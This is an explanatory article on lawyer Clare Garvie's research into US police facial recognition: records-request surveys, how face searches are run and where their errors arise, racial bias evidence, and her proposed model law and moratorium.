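# Clare Garvie on police facial recognition and limits on government surveillance

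## Who Clare Garvie is and what the 2016 survey of police found

Clare Garvie is an American privacy lawyer who studies how police in the United States use face recognition, software that compares images of faces and scores how alike they are. Police mostly use it to identify unknown people. At least one sheriff's office has done so since 2001, and for years most departments told the public little about the practice. Garvie's reports rest largely on documents that she and her colleagues obtained from police departments through public records requests. The first report, *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), estimated that police could search the photos of about half of all American adults, and found that almost no laws limited these searches.

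Before law school, Garvie worked on human rights and international criminal law at the International Center for Transitional Justice. She graduated from Georgetown Law in 2015 and joined its Center on Privacy and Technology, a think tank, as a law fellow, according to WPR's biographical note *Clare Garvie*. She rose to senior associate there. NACDL, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, credits her as lead researcher and author on the Center's 2016 survey, two 2019 reports, and a 2022 report on face recognition in criminal investigations.

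In September 2022, NACDL (2022) announced that she had joined its Fourth Amendment Center, which helps defense lawyers with cases involving new surveillance technology. She then advised the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog agency, as a staff attorney. She is now deputy director of technology law and policy at New York University's Policing Project, according to its *Clare Garvie* page, and she held that post by June 2026.

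### How the software works and what police do with it

Garvie and her co-authors, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle, break face recognition into steps. The algorithm first finds a face in the photo, which engineers call detection. It then scales, rotates and aligns the face so that every face is in the same position. Next, it extracts features that it can express as numbers, such as eye position or skin texture. Finally, it compares those numbers with those from another face and scores their similarity.

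In many systems, the algorithm learns which features matter instead of having an engineer choose them. Developers train it on pairs of photos of the same person, and it gradually gives more weight to the features that best signal a match. The trained algorithm can have millions of variables, so even an expert will struggle to explain why two particular faces scored as they did.

Police submit a probe photo, the image of the unknown person, and the software scores how closely it resembles each photo in a database. It returns either the few photos that score highest or every photo above a set threshold. Police call the people in these photos candidates. In 2016 the FBI's mug shot database returned between two and 50 candidates for each search, and most of them were necessarily the wrong person.

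Police put the software to four main uses. In what Garvie and colleagues call Stop and Identify, a patrol officer meets someone who cannot or will not give a name, takes a photo with a phone or tablet, and gets a result almost at once. In Arrest and Identify, police take a mug shot at booking, add it to their database and may search it against the photos already there, including photos from unsolved crimes. In Investigate and Identify, detectives take an image of a suspect, such as a security camera still or a social media picture, and search it against mug shots or driver's license photos, and the person in the image has no way of knowing about the search.

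In live video surveillance, by contrast, police load pictures of the people they want onto a watchlist, and the software compares every face that passes a camera with that list. It therefore searches everyone who walks by, whether or not police have any interest in them. Police can also scan recorded video this way.

Garvie and colleagues rank these uses by risk and propose a model law based on that ranking. The distinctions also matter for reading statistics, because a count of "agencies that use face recognition" can include both a department that photographs people at traffic stops and one that searches every license photo in its state.

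### What the records requests turned up

In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a description of the FBI's face recognition program. State and local systems were often older than the FBI's, but nobody had compiled a national account of them. Garvie's team spent a year trying to compile one.

The researchers sent 106 records requests to state and local agencies. According to the methodology chapter of *The Perpetual Line-Up*, they chose an agency if it was one of the 50 largest forces in the country or if news stories, company press releases or similar sources suggested that it had tried face recognition. Each request asked for policies, training manuals, audits, contracts and agreements to share databases. The researchers also interviewed officials, visited the Michigan State Police and the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office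 in Florida, and gave the agencies they profiled a chance to correct the drafts.

Ninety agencies gave substantive responses, totaling more than 15,000 pages. Fifty-two were using face recognition or had previously used or acquired it, and eight of those had since dropped it. Another 24 said they did not use it. Thirteen had no relevant records and did not make clear whether they used it, and the Dallas transit police were planning to start. Fifteen agencies never answered. The New York Police Department (NYPD) refused the request outright. Los Angeles police replied that they had no such records, although their own news releases and annual reports had described face recognition projects for ten years.

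The team went looking for known users, so 52 out of 106 doesn't show how common the technology was. *The Perpetual Line-Up* separately estimates that 3,947 of the country's 15,388 state and local agencies, or about one in four, had access to it. A note in the deployment chapter defines access as being able to search the agency's own system or another agency's, or being able to get permission to do so by asking, taking a training course or signing an agreement. The share of agencies that actually ran searches must have been lower. Pennsylvania's system, for example, was open to all 1,020 agencies in the state, and officials from a little over 500 used it.

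Some police used face recognition heavily. Officers from 242 agencies had access to the Pinellas County system and ran about 8,000 searches a month, almost twice the average for the FBI's face recognition unit.

Only four of the 52 agencies had a public policy on using facial recognition: Honolulu, Seattle, the Michigan State Police and San Diego's regional association of governments. At least 24 gave the researchers no policy and were not clearly covered by another agency's. Thirteen clearly required officers to have some degree of suspicion about a person before searching for that person's face, and no agency produced a document requiring a warrant.

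Nine agencies said they audited searches for misuse, but only Michigan's state police provided records of working audits. Pinellas County's written procedure made all mobile searches "subject to audit", but Sheriff Bob Gualtieri told the researchers, "We don't police our users."

The team found only one agency, Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, whose face recognition policy expressly barred officers from tracking people for political, religious or other protected activity. But the rule has an exception for surveillance that "furthers an official law enforcement activity", and an officer could probably describe almost any police operation in those words.

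All these counts depend on what agencies chose to hand over. Many of the documents were partial or redacted. When an agency sent no audit records and did not dispute the request for them, the researchers assumed that it did no audits. Some departments probably had better internal rules than the survey recorded. Undisclosed rules would not change the count of public policies, though, because a policy is public only if outsiders can find it.

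### Where the 117 million comes from

The report's most widely repeated finding is that police could search the faces of 117 million adults, 48% of the adult population. Garvie and colleagues calculated that figure from state totals, not from a database of 117 million people.

They began with the states that let police or the FBI run or request face searches of driver's license and ID photos. Their own records requests turned up 19 agencies in eight states with this kind of access. They added the GAO's findings and some newspaper surveys from 2013, which they checked where they could, and arrived at 26 states. According to federal highway statistics, those states had 119,409,269 licensed drivers in 2014, of whom 117,673,662 were adults. The Census Bureau estimated that there were 245,273,438 American adults that year, so the adult drivers in those states made up 48% of the total.

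The newspapers had also named Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi and South Dakota, where the team could not confirm that police had access. Including them would raise the total to 129 million adults, or 53%. The 2016 text uses the more careful "one in two", while Georgetown Law's later summary page for *The Perpetual Line-Up* uses "more than half" of adults, which is true only if the four unconfirmed states are included.

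The count of 117 million searchable people is likely low, because it covers licensed drivers in 26 states and leaves out anyone in other states whose face police could search only through a mug shot. Being searchable means only that software may compare a driver's photo with a suspect's when an officer runs a search, and nearly always nothing follows. Between August 2011 and December 2015, the FBI's face recognition unit ran 36,420 searches of license and mug shot databases in 16 states. Only 210 of them, or 0.6%, produced likely candidates for further investigation, and nobody outside the FBI knows how many of those candidates were the right person. Few drivers can have come under suspicion through these searches, which also means the searches can seldom have helped investigators.

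Garvie and her colleagues objected that license photos come from everyone who drives, whereas the FBI's DNA and fingerprint databases grew mainly out of arrests and crime scenes. This objection applies no matter how many people police end up investigating. Sheriff Gualtieri answered that "Driving is a privilege", so drivers hand over their photos by choice. Garvie and her colleagues replied that people in rural states have little choice about driving, and that most applicants would be surprised to learn that a license enrolls them in criminal searches. They called the benefits of the technology real and police use of it inevitable, and asked for rules rather than a ban.

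### What followed, and the scale of use in 2026

On the day the report came out, more than 50 civil liberties groups that had read it in advance asked the Justice Department's civil rights division to investigate police face recognition, according to The Intercept's *Study*, a news article published that day. Georgetown Law lists several later results. A Maryland legislator introduced a bill based on the report's model. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the FBI's searches, where the Center's director testified. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that tests these algorithms, added regular tests for demographic bias. The American Civil Liberties Union used the research to end Vermont's face searches of license photos.

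The Center compiled this list itself, and civil liberties groups had been raising similar concerns since at least 2002, so some of what it lists might have happened anyway. Vermont looks like the strongest case. A state law already barred the motor vehicles department from using biometrics to identify license applicants, but the department had been searching 1.8 million license and ID photos at the FBI's request.

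Only partial figures exist for how widely police use facial recognition today, and they measure different things. A 2021 GAO survey found that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used the technology. For local police, the closest thing to a recent count comes from Clearview AI, a company that copies photos from social networks and other public web pages and sells police the ability to search them. Clearview claimed 3,100 law enforcement clients in the United States in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. That is equal to about a fifth of the state and local agencies in the 2016 estimate, though Clearview's total includes federal clients.

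Clearview's database has grown much faster than any government's could. It held 3 billion images in March 2020, according to Fortune (2020), and 50 billion by June 2024, according to Biometric Update. The company's description in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*, a page current in September 2026, gives more than 70 billion. One person may appear in hundreds of these images, so the total cannot be compared with the 117 million people. The 2016 question of which states open their license photos matters less now, because police in a state that keeps those photos closed can still look for the same faces in Clearview's collection.

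Federal agencies are also buying from Clearview. Customs and Border Protection signed a deal with the company in February 2026, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already had a $9.2 million contract, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Clearview has also built a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research on the person's background and associates, according to Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026).

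Most recently, face scanning has returned to street stops, now using federal records. In late 2025 Customs and Border Protection released a face-scanning app for local police who do immigration work, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. ICE has its own version. According to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), the app compares a scanned face with more than 250 million government records, including visa records. The officer then receives either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for obtaining more information from ICE. The Department of Homeland Security keeps the photo for 15 years and acknowledges in its own analysis that some of the people scanned could be US citizens. About 1,300 police agencies belong to the program that the app appears to serve, but the number using it is not public. Garvie told NPR that she could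 not tell from the department's document whether officers need grounds for a stop before they scan someone. The department maintains that its methods are constitutional.

Some police agencies now disclose more about facial recognition than they did in 2016. The NYPD, which once refused Garvie's request entirely, now publishes a policy, and its *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes searches against a gallery of arrest and parole photos. Virginia requires state, local and campus police to post information on their use every year, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) analyzes what they posted. In Detroit, after three misidentifications and the lawsuits that followed, police ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead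 to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A tally of agencies that use facial recognition would not show that drop, because Detroit would count as one user in both years.

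## How a police face search is run and where it goes wrong

A police face search alternates between officers' decisions and software calculations, and an error at almost any step can lead police to the wrong person. Garvie described the steps in May 2023 in *The Champion*, NACDL's magazine. An officer chooses a probe photo, chooses a database, sometimes edits the photo, runs the algorithm, and reviews the candidates. Many of her examples come from a report she wrote in 2019, after Georgetown's Center sued the NYPD for public records and obtained thousands of pages. In that report, she applied the computing rule "garbage in, garbage out" to the images that police submit.

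### Choosing the probe photo

When a camera has filmed a suspect for several seconds, or the suspect has a social media account, the officer chooses which image to submit. Blur, bad lighting, a turned head, a hat or a mask removes information that the software and the reviewing officer need. In 2023 Garvie found no nationwide minimum standard for photo quality in the United States.

In April 2017 a CVS store camera in New York City recorded someone apparently stealing beer. The image was pixelated and showed only part of the face, and the NYPD's search returned nothing useful. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives found good photos of Harrelson on Google and searched with those instead. They picked someone from the results who they thought resembled the suspect, and police eventually arrested that person for petit larceny. The NYPD also used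 a photo of a New York Knicks player to look for a man wanted for assault in Brooklyn.

A search like this can only find people who look like Harrelson. Two people who each look a bit like Harrelson may look little like each other, so the software's ranking gave police very little reason to think the person they arrested had stolen the beer, though that person may well have done it.

Sketches work little better. At least half a dozen departments allowed or encouraged officers to search with drawings or computer composites made from a witness's description. Garvie cites a 2013 test in which Scott Klum and colleagues ran sketches through software from Cognitec, a company that advertised this use to police. The software searched 10,000 faces and returned the 200 closest. Those 200 included the right person in 4.1% of searches with hand-drawn sketches and 6.7% with composites. Picking 200 faces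 at random would have succeeded 2% of the time.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) got better results with sketches in 2014. Its five best algorithms ranked the right person in the top 50 out of 640,000 in 19% to 27% of searches. But NIST's artists drew from a photo of the person, which no police artist can do. Tom Markiewicz, an NYPD detective, told an audience in 2018 that "sketches do not work". Usually a failed sketch search only wastes time, but it is dangerous if a reviewer picks somebody anyway, because there is no photo of the suspect to check the choice against.

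Garvie recommends that police stop using celebrity lookalikes and stop submitting sketches to systems not designed for them. She also wants police to discard photos that fall below minimum standards for pixel density and for how much of the face is visible. Police would lose some genuine leads, and where to draw the line depends on the software. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, tested how well two research algorithms could pick a person out of six similar faces. On computer-generated faces, the better algorithm chose correctly 95.6% of the time. When the probe combined a turned head, low light, and dark glasses or a mask, its accuracy was 88.4%, while the weaker algorithm's fell to 63.1%. The right person was always in the line-up, so these results don't give error rates for police searches, but they suggest that a photo good enough for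 one product may be too poor for another.

### Choosing the database

The officer may also choose which photos to search. If the right person isn't among them, every candidate is wrong, and the software may still return a full list. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that automated uses, such as boarding an aircraft, need a minimum score below which the system reports no match. For police investigations, where people review the results, NIST considers it appropriate to measure accuracy by rank with no minimum score, which means some candidate always ranks first.

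Larger databases are more likely to contain the right person, but they also contain more lookalikes. Old photos are harder for both people and software to match. The name attached to a photo from the internet may be an alias or belong to a fake account.

Garvie's 2019 recommendations include no rule for choosing a database. The 2016 survey did include one: mug shots should be the default, and agencies should regularly remove innocent people from them. This proposal is mainly about privacy, and it could make searches more or less accurate. A mug shot database has fewer lookalikes than a state's license photos, but it leaves out offenders police have never booked.

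### Editing the photo

Many systems let officers edit the probe photo before the search. Some edits are minor, such as cropping, but NYPD detectives also replaced or filled in parts of faces. In one case they searched Google for "Black Male Model" and pasted the model's lips over a suspect's open mouth. They also pasted open eyes over closed ones, mirrored half a face to replace the hidden half, and used a cloning tool to create a missing cheek and chin. To make what they called a "virtual probe", they blended photos of two people who looked alike, hoping to find one of them. The NYPD and other agencies also used 3D software that turns a face toward the camera and fills in the unseen parts, based partly on the measurements of an average face.

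Garvie compares these edits to altering fingerprints. If an examiner drew in the missing lines of a blurred print, or mirrored half a print to complete it, there would be a scandal, and courts might have to revisit thousands of cases. The comparison is fair for pasted features. Lines an examiner draws are a guess about the finger, so a suspect whose print agrees with them has matched the guess. A mouth pasted in from another face is a guess in the same way. The comparison doesn't fit cropping, which adds nothing to the face.

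Editing also makes the confidence score misleading. The software cannot distinguish the parts of an image that came from the crime scene from those added later, so its score measures how closely a candidate resembles the whole edited image. In Garvie's example, the software returns a candidate with a score of 95%, although only 60% of the face in the edited photo belongs to the suspect and someone made up the rest. Even with an unedited photo, that score would not mean a 95% chance that the two people are the same. NIST warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities, and each developer chooses its own scale, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000.

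Police have searched with kinds of edited photos that nobody has tested, so the harm from these edits is unknown. In one NYPD example, a suspect's eyes were turned to the side and the search found nothing. Detectives then pasted in eyes that faced the camera, and the search returned a possible match, but that is no evidence that the match was right.

Garvie would ban pasting other people's features into a search photo. Police should record every other edit, keep each version of the photo, and compare the candidates with the original. That comparison should take almost no effort and would let a reviewer notice when a candidate resembles only the features added in editing.

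### The algorithm's search

The algorithm has improved more than any other step since Garvie began her work. In a 2016 survey, Garvie and her colleagues found only two agencies, in San Francisco and the Seattle region, that had made their purchase depend on accuracy tests or thresholds. The vendor FaceFirst advertised 95% accuracy, but its San Diego contract disclaimed liability for failing to reach it. Garvie and her colleagues urged police to demand tests before buying and to repeat them under working conditions.

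Today's best algorithms are far more accurate than that 95%, at least on good photos. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes NIST's results. By early 2025, the best algorithm missed a correct match only about once in 2,000 searches when it compared a new mug shot against 1.6 million others. At that setting, it returned a wrong person in about one in 300 searches for someone who wasn't in the database. Errors on this task had fallen by a factor of five since 2020. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor based in France, announced that it ranked first in NIST's latest mug shot searches, including one of 12 million people, but the announcement gives no error rates for those searches.

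These results show that the software can work, but not how far a detective can trust a search on a store camera image. NIST (2020) attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent mug shots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and expects accuracy to decline in other conditions. When the algorithm that did best on mug shots searched visa photos for faces captured at a kiosk, it missed about one match in 30, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is about 18 times its miss rate on mug shots, and a kiosk photo is still much better than most surveillance images. The once-in-300 figure also depends on a minimum score. An investigator who asks for the 50 closest faces, whatever their scores, removes that protection and must rely on the reviewer.

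### Reviewing the candidates

Garvie thinks human review, which police often describe as the safeguard against a bad match, may be the riskiest step in a face search. The software has already narrowed the field to people who look alike, and in most places the officer choosing among them needs no training or certification.

The main evidence comes from Australia. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people with real passport photos and the software that the country's passport office used to catch fraud. For each target photo, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million. In half the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photo of the target. Participants had to find the target or say that the target wasn't there.

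In the first experiment, 36 students answered correctly 45% of the time for adult faces and 39% for children's. The second compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work, and with seven specialist examiners. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The untrained group got 47.6% right and the officers 48.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% without accusing anyone. David White or one of his co-authors later wrote that an average person picks the wrong face in 40% of decisions, in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly* (2018).

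The seven specialists did much better, at 69.1%, mostly because they picked the wrong person less often. Years on the job made no difference within either group of staff. These results support the system of trained examiners that Garvie and her colleagues asked for in 2016, although the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of natural talent. Only eight of the systems in their survey had specialists to narrow down the matches.

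Police searches differ from the experiment in ways that could make errors either less or more likely. A detective can take longer than 18 seconds, and today's software is better at finding the right person. But passport photos are clearer than most crime scene images, police lists can run to hundreds of faces, and the suspect may appear in far fewer than half of those lists.

Reviewers may also see information that has nothing to do with the face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of such information on 149 people recruited online. Each person compared photos of two robbery suspects with three candidates apiece, all of them presumably innocent. For one suspect, the researchers attached a biographical detail to each candidate at random. Of the participants who picked someone, 51%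 chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% chose the man who had been in prison when the robbery happened, and 23% chose the man who had served in the military.

For the other suspect, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, giving it 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But they were no more likely to identify that man as the robber. The three candidates received 35%, 32% and 34% of the picks.

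So the experiment is good evidence that a criminal record can sway a choice, but much weaker evidence that a score can. The candidates with biographies were all Black and those with scores were all white, so race might explain the difference between the two results. Only 14% of participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. The participants also weren't professionals, though real reviewers often lack training too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 GAO finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

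Garvie proposes having two analysts review the list separately and passing on a lead only if both choose the same photo. Stewart and Kukucka would also hide criminal records and scores, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The two proposals work best together, because two analysts who see the same criminal record may make the same mistake.

### Do the errors compound?

In Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science*, published in 2022, Garvie concluded that face recognition, as police currently use it, is likely an unreliable source of evidence about identity, and that human and machine errors may compound each other. She told Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement Use* that police had used it for 20 years without asking "how reliable are the results of the search?"

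A human check normally reduces errors, because the reviewer can reject a wrong candidate. It fails when the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes, and there is reason to think they do. Among wrong candidates, many algorithms give the highest scores to people who share the suspect's race, sex and age, and human reviewers also confuse these people with the suspect. White and colleagues found that participants made about as many errors when the target was absent as when the target was present. They suspect that software searching a huge database finds more convincing lookalikes than researchers did when they chose faces by hand for earlier studies.

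They estimated that human error could halve the accuracy of a system like the one they tested. This estimate is the closest thing here to a measurement of the whole search, but it concerns passport fraud. In 2023 Garvie wrote that no study had comprehensively evaluated the combination of algorithm and officer that police rely on. So when she says "likely", she is inferring from the separate steps. That inference is reasonable when an untrained officer reviews blurry or edited photos, but much less secure when the search uses a clear photo, a current algorithm and two trained examiners.

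RAND's *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) concludes that nobody has yet measured the technology's benefits and weighed them against its risks, so its supporters lack a measurement too. Agencies could start collecting the missing data cheaply. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to the lists that staff review at work, and Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died.

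### The racial bias argument

Garvie's argument about race has three parts, and better software can fix only one of them.

Garvie's first point is about whom police search for. She cites San Diego, where police used face recognition on people of color up to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would predict. A figure from one area can't establish a national pattern or explain why the gap arose. But if police search for some groups more often, those groups face more of the errors even when the software is equally accurate for every group.

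The second part concerns the database. Black people made up about 27% of those in a set of police mug shots that NIST (2019) used for testing, roughly twice their share of the US population. This matters for accuracy as well as fairness, as a formula from NIST (2022) makes clear:

FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j (FMR_ij × n_j)

Here FPIR_i is the chance that a search for someone from group i, who isn't in the database, wrongly returns someone who scores above the minimum. FMR_ij is how often the algorithm confuses a person from group i with one from group j, and n_j is the number of people from group j in the database. Suppose an algorithm confuses two Black men of similar age once in ten million comparisons. If the database holds 100,000 such men, about 1% of these searches will wrongly return one of them. If it holds 200,000, about 2% will, even though the algorithm is the same. Not every algorithm follows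 this formula, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* confirms that when one does, having more people from an affected group in the database magnifies the gap between groups.

The third part is about whom the algorithms misidentify, and Garvie's critics have a serious reply to her on this. In 2016 she and her colleagues relied on a study co-authored by the FBI, which suggested that the algorithms were less accurate on Black faces, and noted that nobody independently tested for racial bias. NIST (2019) then tested 189 algorithms. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, stressed that some of the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" racial gaps in false matches. Most algorithms were also less likely to miss a correct match for Black men than for white men.

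NIST's 2025 results partly support the strongest current version of this reply, which is that the best algorithms make so few errors that any gap between groups hardly matters. The gaps are relatively small for missed matches but much larger for false matches. Among the ten top performers, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the best algorithm, the rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. These figures come from comparing pairs of photos and use country of birth as a stand-in for race. Small groups and mislabeled photos can inflate them. The chief scientist of one leading company puts the racial gap in practice at about 1.5 times.

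Some algorithms have only small demographic gaps in false match rates when searching a database. NIST's examples from December 2025 include false match rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, but one algorithm's rates stay within three times the Eastern European figure. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which could account for the smaller gap.

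Many leading algorithms still produce more false matches for some groups, but it is no longer true that face recognition is less accurate on Black people across the board. A department therefore needs to know which algorithm it has bought. It is uncertain whether the gaps grow on surveillance images, because NIST lacks a large set of such images with known identities. The points about whom police search for and who is in the database apply however good the algorithm is.

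### What the NYPD's numbers can tell us

From October 2011 to April 2017, the NYPD counted 3,817 possible matches from face searches. Of these, 2,878 led to arrests, 549 were further identifications, 385 were still pending and 5 were misidentifications. One footnote in Garvie's 2019 report calls the 3,817 "searches", but another gives this breakdown, which adds up to the total and shows that they were possible matches. The count therefore leaves out searches that produced no possible match.

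The rate of mistakes that someone discovered and recorded is 5 in 3,817, or 0.13% (about one in 760). The full error rate is unknown because an arrest shows only that police acted on an identification. If they arrested the wrong person and nobody found out, that case is counted among the 2,878 arrests and looks like a success.

The 385 pending cases had no outcome. Counting them all as mistakes would raise the figure to 10.2%, but the true figure could be even higher because the arrests may include errors too. The total also leaves out searches that produced no possible match, so it doesn't show how often the system failed to find someone who was in the database.

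To calculate an error rate, someone would have to sample the possible matches and identify the person in each probe photo using evidence independent of the search. The records do show that the reviewer's choice has serious consequences, since three out of four possible matches ended in an arrest.

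## What limits the law should set

Clearer photos and trained reviewers would make face searches more accurate, but they would not settle whose faces police may search for, or when. In 2016 Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle proposed rules in a bill that Congress or a state could adopt. They modeled it on the Wiretap Act, a federal law that requires investigators to get a judge's order before listening in on private calls. By 2019 Garvie wanted police to stop using face recognition altogether until lawmakers had decided what to allow.

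### The 2016 scheme

Garvie and her co-authors did not think a single rule could fit every use. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition*, a chapter of the 2016 report, grades each use on five factors:

- whether police are looking for a particular suspect or scanning everyone
- whether the database holds mug shots or the photos of millions of law-abiding people
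- whether the person can tell that a search is happening
- whether police want to locate someone now or investigate something in the past
- whether the practice resembles an established one, such as fingerprinting

No court had ruled directly on police face recognition, so they drew these factors from existing police practice and from general principles of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches.

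They then sorted the uses into three tiers. Searching mug shots for a particular person is moderate risk. Searching driver's license photos is high risk because it puts every driver in a state into a criminal line-up. Face surveillance, the continuous scanning of everyone who passes a camera, is very high risk. The factors don't determine the tier mechanically. Photographing someone at a street stop is new and happens almost in real time, both of which count against it, but they put it in the moderate tier because the person can at least see the officer taking a picture.

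The rules differ even within that tier. An officer at a stop would need only reasonable suspicion, the modest level of evidence that already justifies the stop. A detective trying to identify a face in a video still would also have to be investigating a felony. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *Recommendations* explains that an officer's safety at a stop may depend on knowing who the person is, and that the state has a strong interest in identifying someone it has arrested. Neither reason applies to the detective's search. Nobody outside the department sees that search, so an officer could otherwise use a trivial offense such as jaywalking as a pretext for identifying a peaceful protester.

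### One robbery photo, three searches

Suppose a store camera films a stranger robbing a cashier at gunpoint, and a detective has a clear still. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *Model Face Recognition Legislation* (2016) would let the detective search mug shots without asking a judge, given reasonable suspicion that the person in the photo had committed a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Robbery would meet that standard, but the CVS beer theft, which ended in a petit larceny charge, would not. The search would also cover fewer people than in most places, because every six months the database's custodian would have to delete photos of anyone whom police released without charge or a court did not convict.

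If that search fails and the detective wants to try license photos, a prosecutor has to apply to a judge. The judge must find probable cause, the level of evidence that an arrest requires, to believe that the person in the photo committed one of the serious crimes listed in the Wiretap Act, which include robbery. The judge must also find that ordinary methods, including the mug shot search, have failed or probably would. The order names the photo and the database, and police have at most seven days to use it.

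Putting the robber on a live watchlist would usually be illegal, however strong the evidence. Police would need an emergency involving immediate danger of death or serious injury, and the robbery wouldn't qualify because it ended last Tuesday. If the robber had disappeared after threatening to shoot a former partner, a judge could allow scanning at specified places for up to seven days, renewable a week at a time. If there was no time to ask a judge first, police could start scanning and apply within 12 hours.

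The probable cause requirement mainly protects people whom no evidence connects to a crime, such as those in a photo of a crowd. The video, however, shows a robbery, so there is probable cause to believe that the person in it committed one, even before anybody knows who that is. A judge could properly approve the search and the software could still return the wrong person. Protection against that error has to come from another part of the bill, which requires independent accuracy tests.

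The bill also sets penalties for illegal searches. Courts would exclude the evidence, and anyone police had illegally searched for could sue for at least $50,000. Agencies would have to audit their searches every year and publish the results. Police could not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless the record was relevant to an authorized investigation and police reasonably suspected the person of a crime. The suspicion requirement would close the loophole in Ohio's policy.

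### From rules to a moratorium

In 2016 Garvie and her colleagues wrote that their report "does not aim to stop" police use of face recognition, but they urged police to pause searches of driver's license photos until legislatures decided whether to allow them. Many departments were running these searches although no legislature had voted to let them.

In May 2019 *America Under Watch*, which Garvie wrote with Laura Moy for the Center on Privacy & Technology, extended her earlier request to all police use of facial recognition. It called for a moratorium at every level of government and said that places wanting an outright ban were "amply justified."

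Most of the report is about face surveillance in two cities. In July 2017, Detroit signed a three-year contract, worth just over $1 million, for software that could scan at least 100 video feeds at once and compare the faces with 500,000 mug shots. The feeds were to come from Project Green Light, a program in which businesses buy cameras that stream to police headquarters and get faster responses to their 911 calls in return. By April 2019, more than 500 places had joined, including 11 churches, eight schools and at least 15 clinics. Detroit's policy prohibited face searches based solely on people's religious or political activities, but Garvie and Moy pointed out that a camera at a church or an addiction clinic could still reveal such private matters. Neither the program's website nor the agreements that businesses signed mentioned face recognition.

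In Chicago, the same vendor described a system that could draw on nearly 20,000 cameras and about seven million mug shots. Chicago police wrote to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on November 10, 2016 that they did not use face recognition in real time, but on the same day the vendor signed an agreement to maintain the real-time software.

Detroit's police chief, James Craig, wrote to Garvie that a draft of the report contained "conjecture and unsupported speculation", according to Deadline Detroit. Craig was right about the limits of the documents, which show that both cities bought the capability but not that either was routinely scanning crowds. Still, a city that has bought such a system can turn it on without a public vote, and no law prohibited this.

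Garvie and Moy justified the moratorium by citing abuses and evidence of bias that had surfaced since 2016, but some of their examples support it better than others. Baltimore County police had used face recognition to find and arrest people protesting the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody. The 2016 bill was meant to restrain this kind of use. In their second example, Sri Lankan authorities wrongly identified a Brown University student as a suspect in the country's Easter bombings, which shows little about American police. They also cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, but it tested software that classifies faces as male or female, which is a different task from identifying someone.

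The better argument for a moratorium is that it gives police a reason to want a law, since the searches stop until lawmakers act. Under the 2016 plan, police could keep searching mug shots until a legislature passed rules, so they benefited from delay.

### The House hearing

Garvie made the constitutional case to the House Oversight Committee on May 22, 2019. In the published transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2019), four witnesses wanted new limits immediately, and a fifth feared a total halt.

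Garvie began with the Fourth Amendment. Police can secretly scan the faces of a crowd from across the street, which they can't do with fingerprints. She relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for records of where someone's cell phone has been. The comparison works well for a network of cameras that follows a person around a city, but less well for a single search on a robbery photo, which doesn't track anyone. The Court also expressly said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

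On the First Amendment, Garvie argued that the Supreme Court protects anonymous speech and association, and that people may stay away from a protest if police can identify everyone there. On equal protection, she argued that errors would fall mostly on Black Americans. She was prudent to say only that police use "may not comport" with the principle, because courts usually require proof that the government meant to discriminate. She also argued that police violate due process when they arrest people based on flawed searches and then don't tell them about the search.

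Garvie did not want a permanent ban on every use. Representative Robin Kelly asked her about a proposal to let police use face recognition only on people they had already detained. Garvie thought some communities might reasonably allow this where police had probable cause, needed to identify someone in custody, and "fingerprinting has failed." She wanted legislatures, not police departments, to make that choice. She also told the committee that federal grants had paid for most state and local systems, so Congress could attach conditions to the money.

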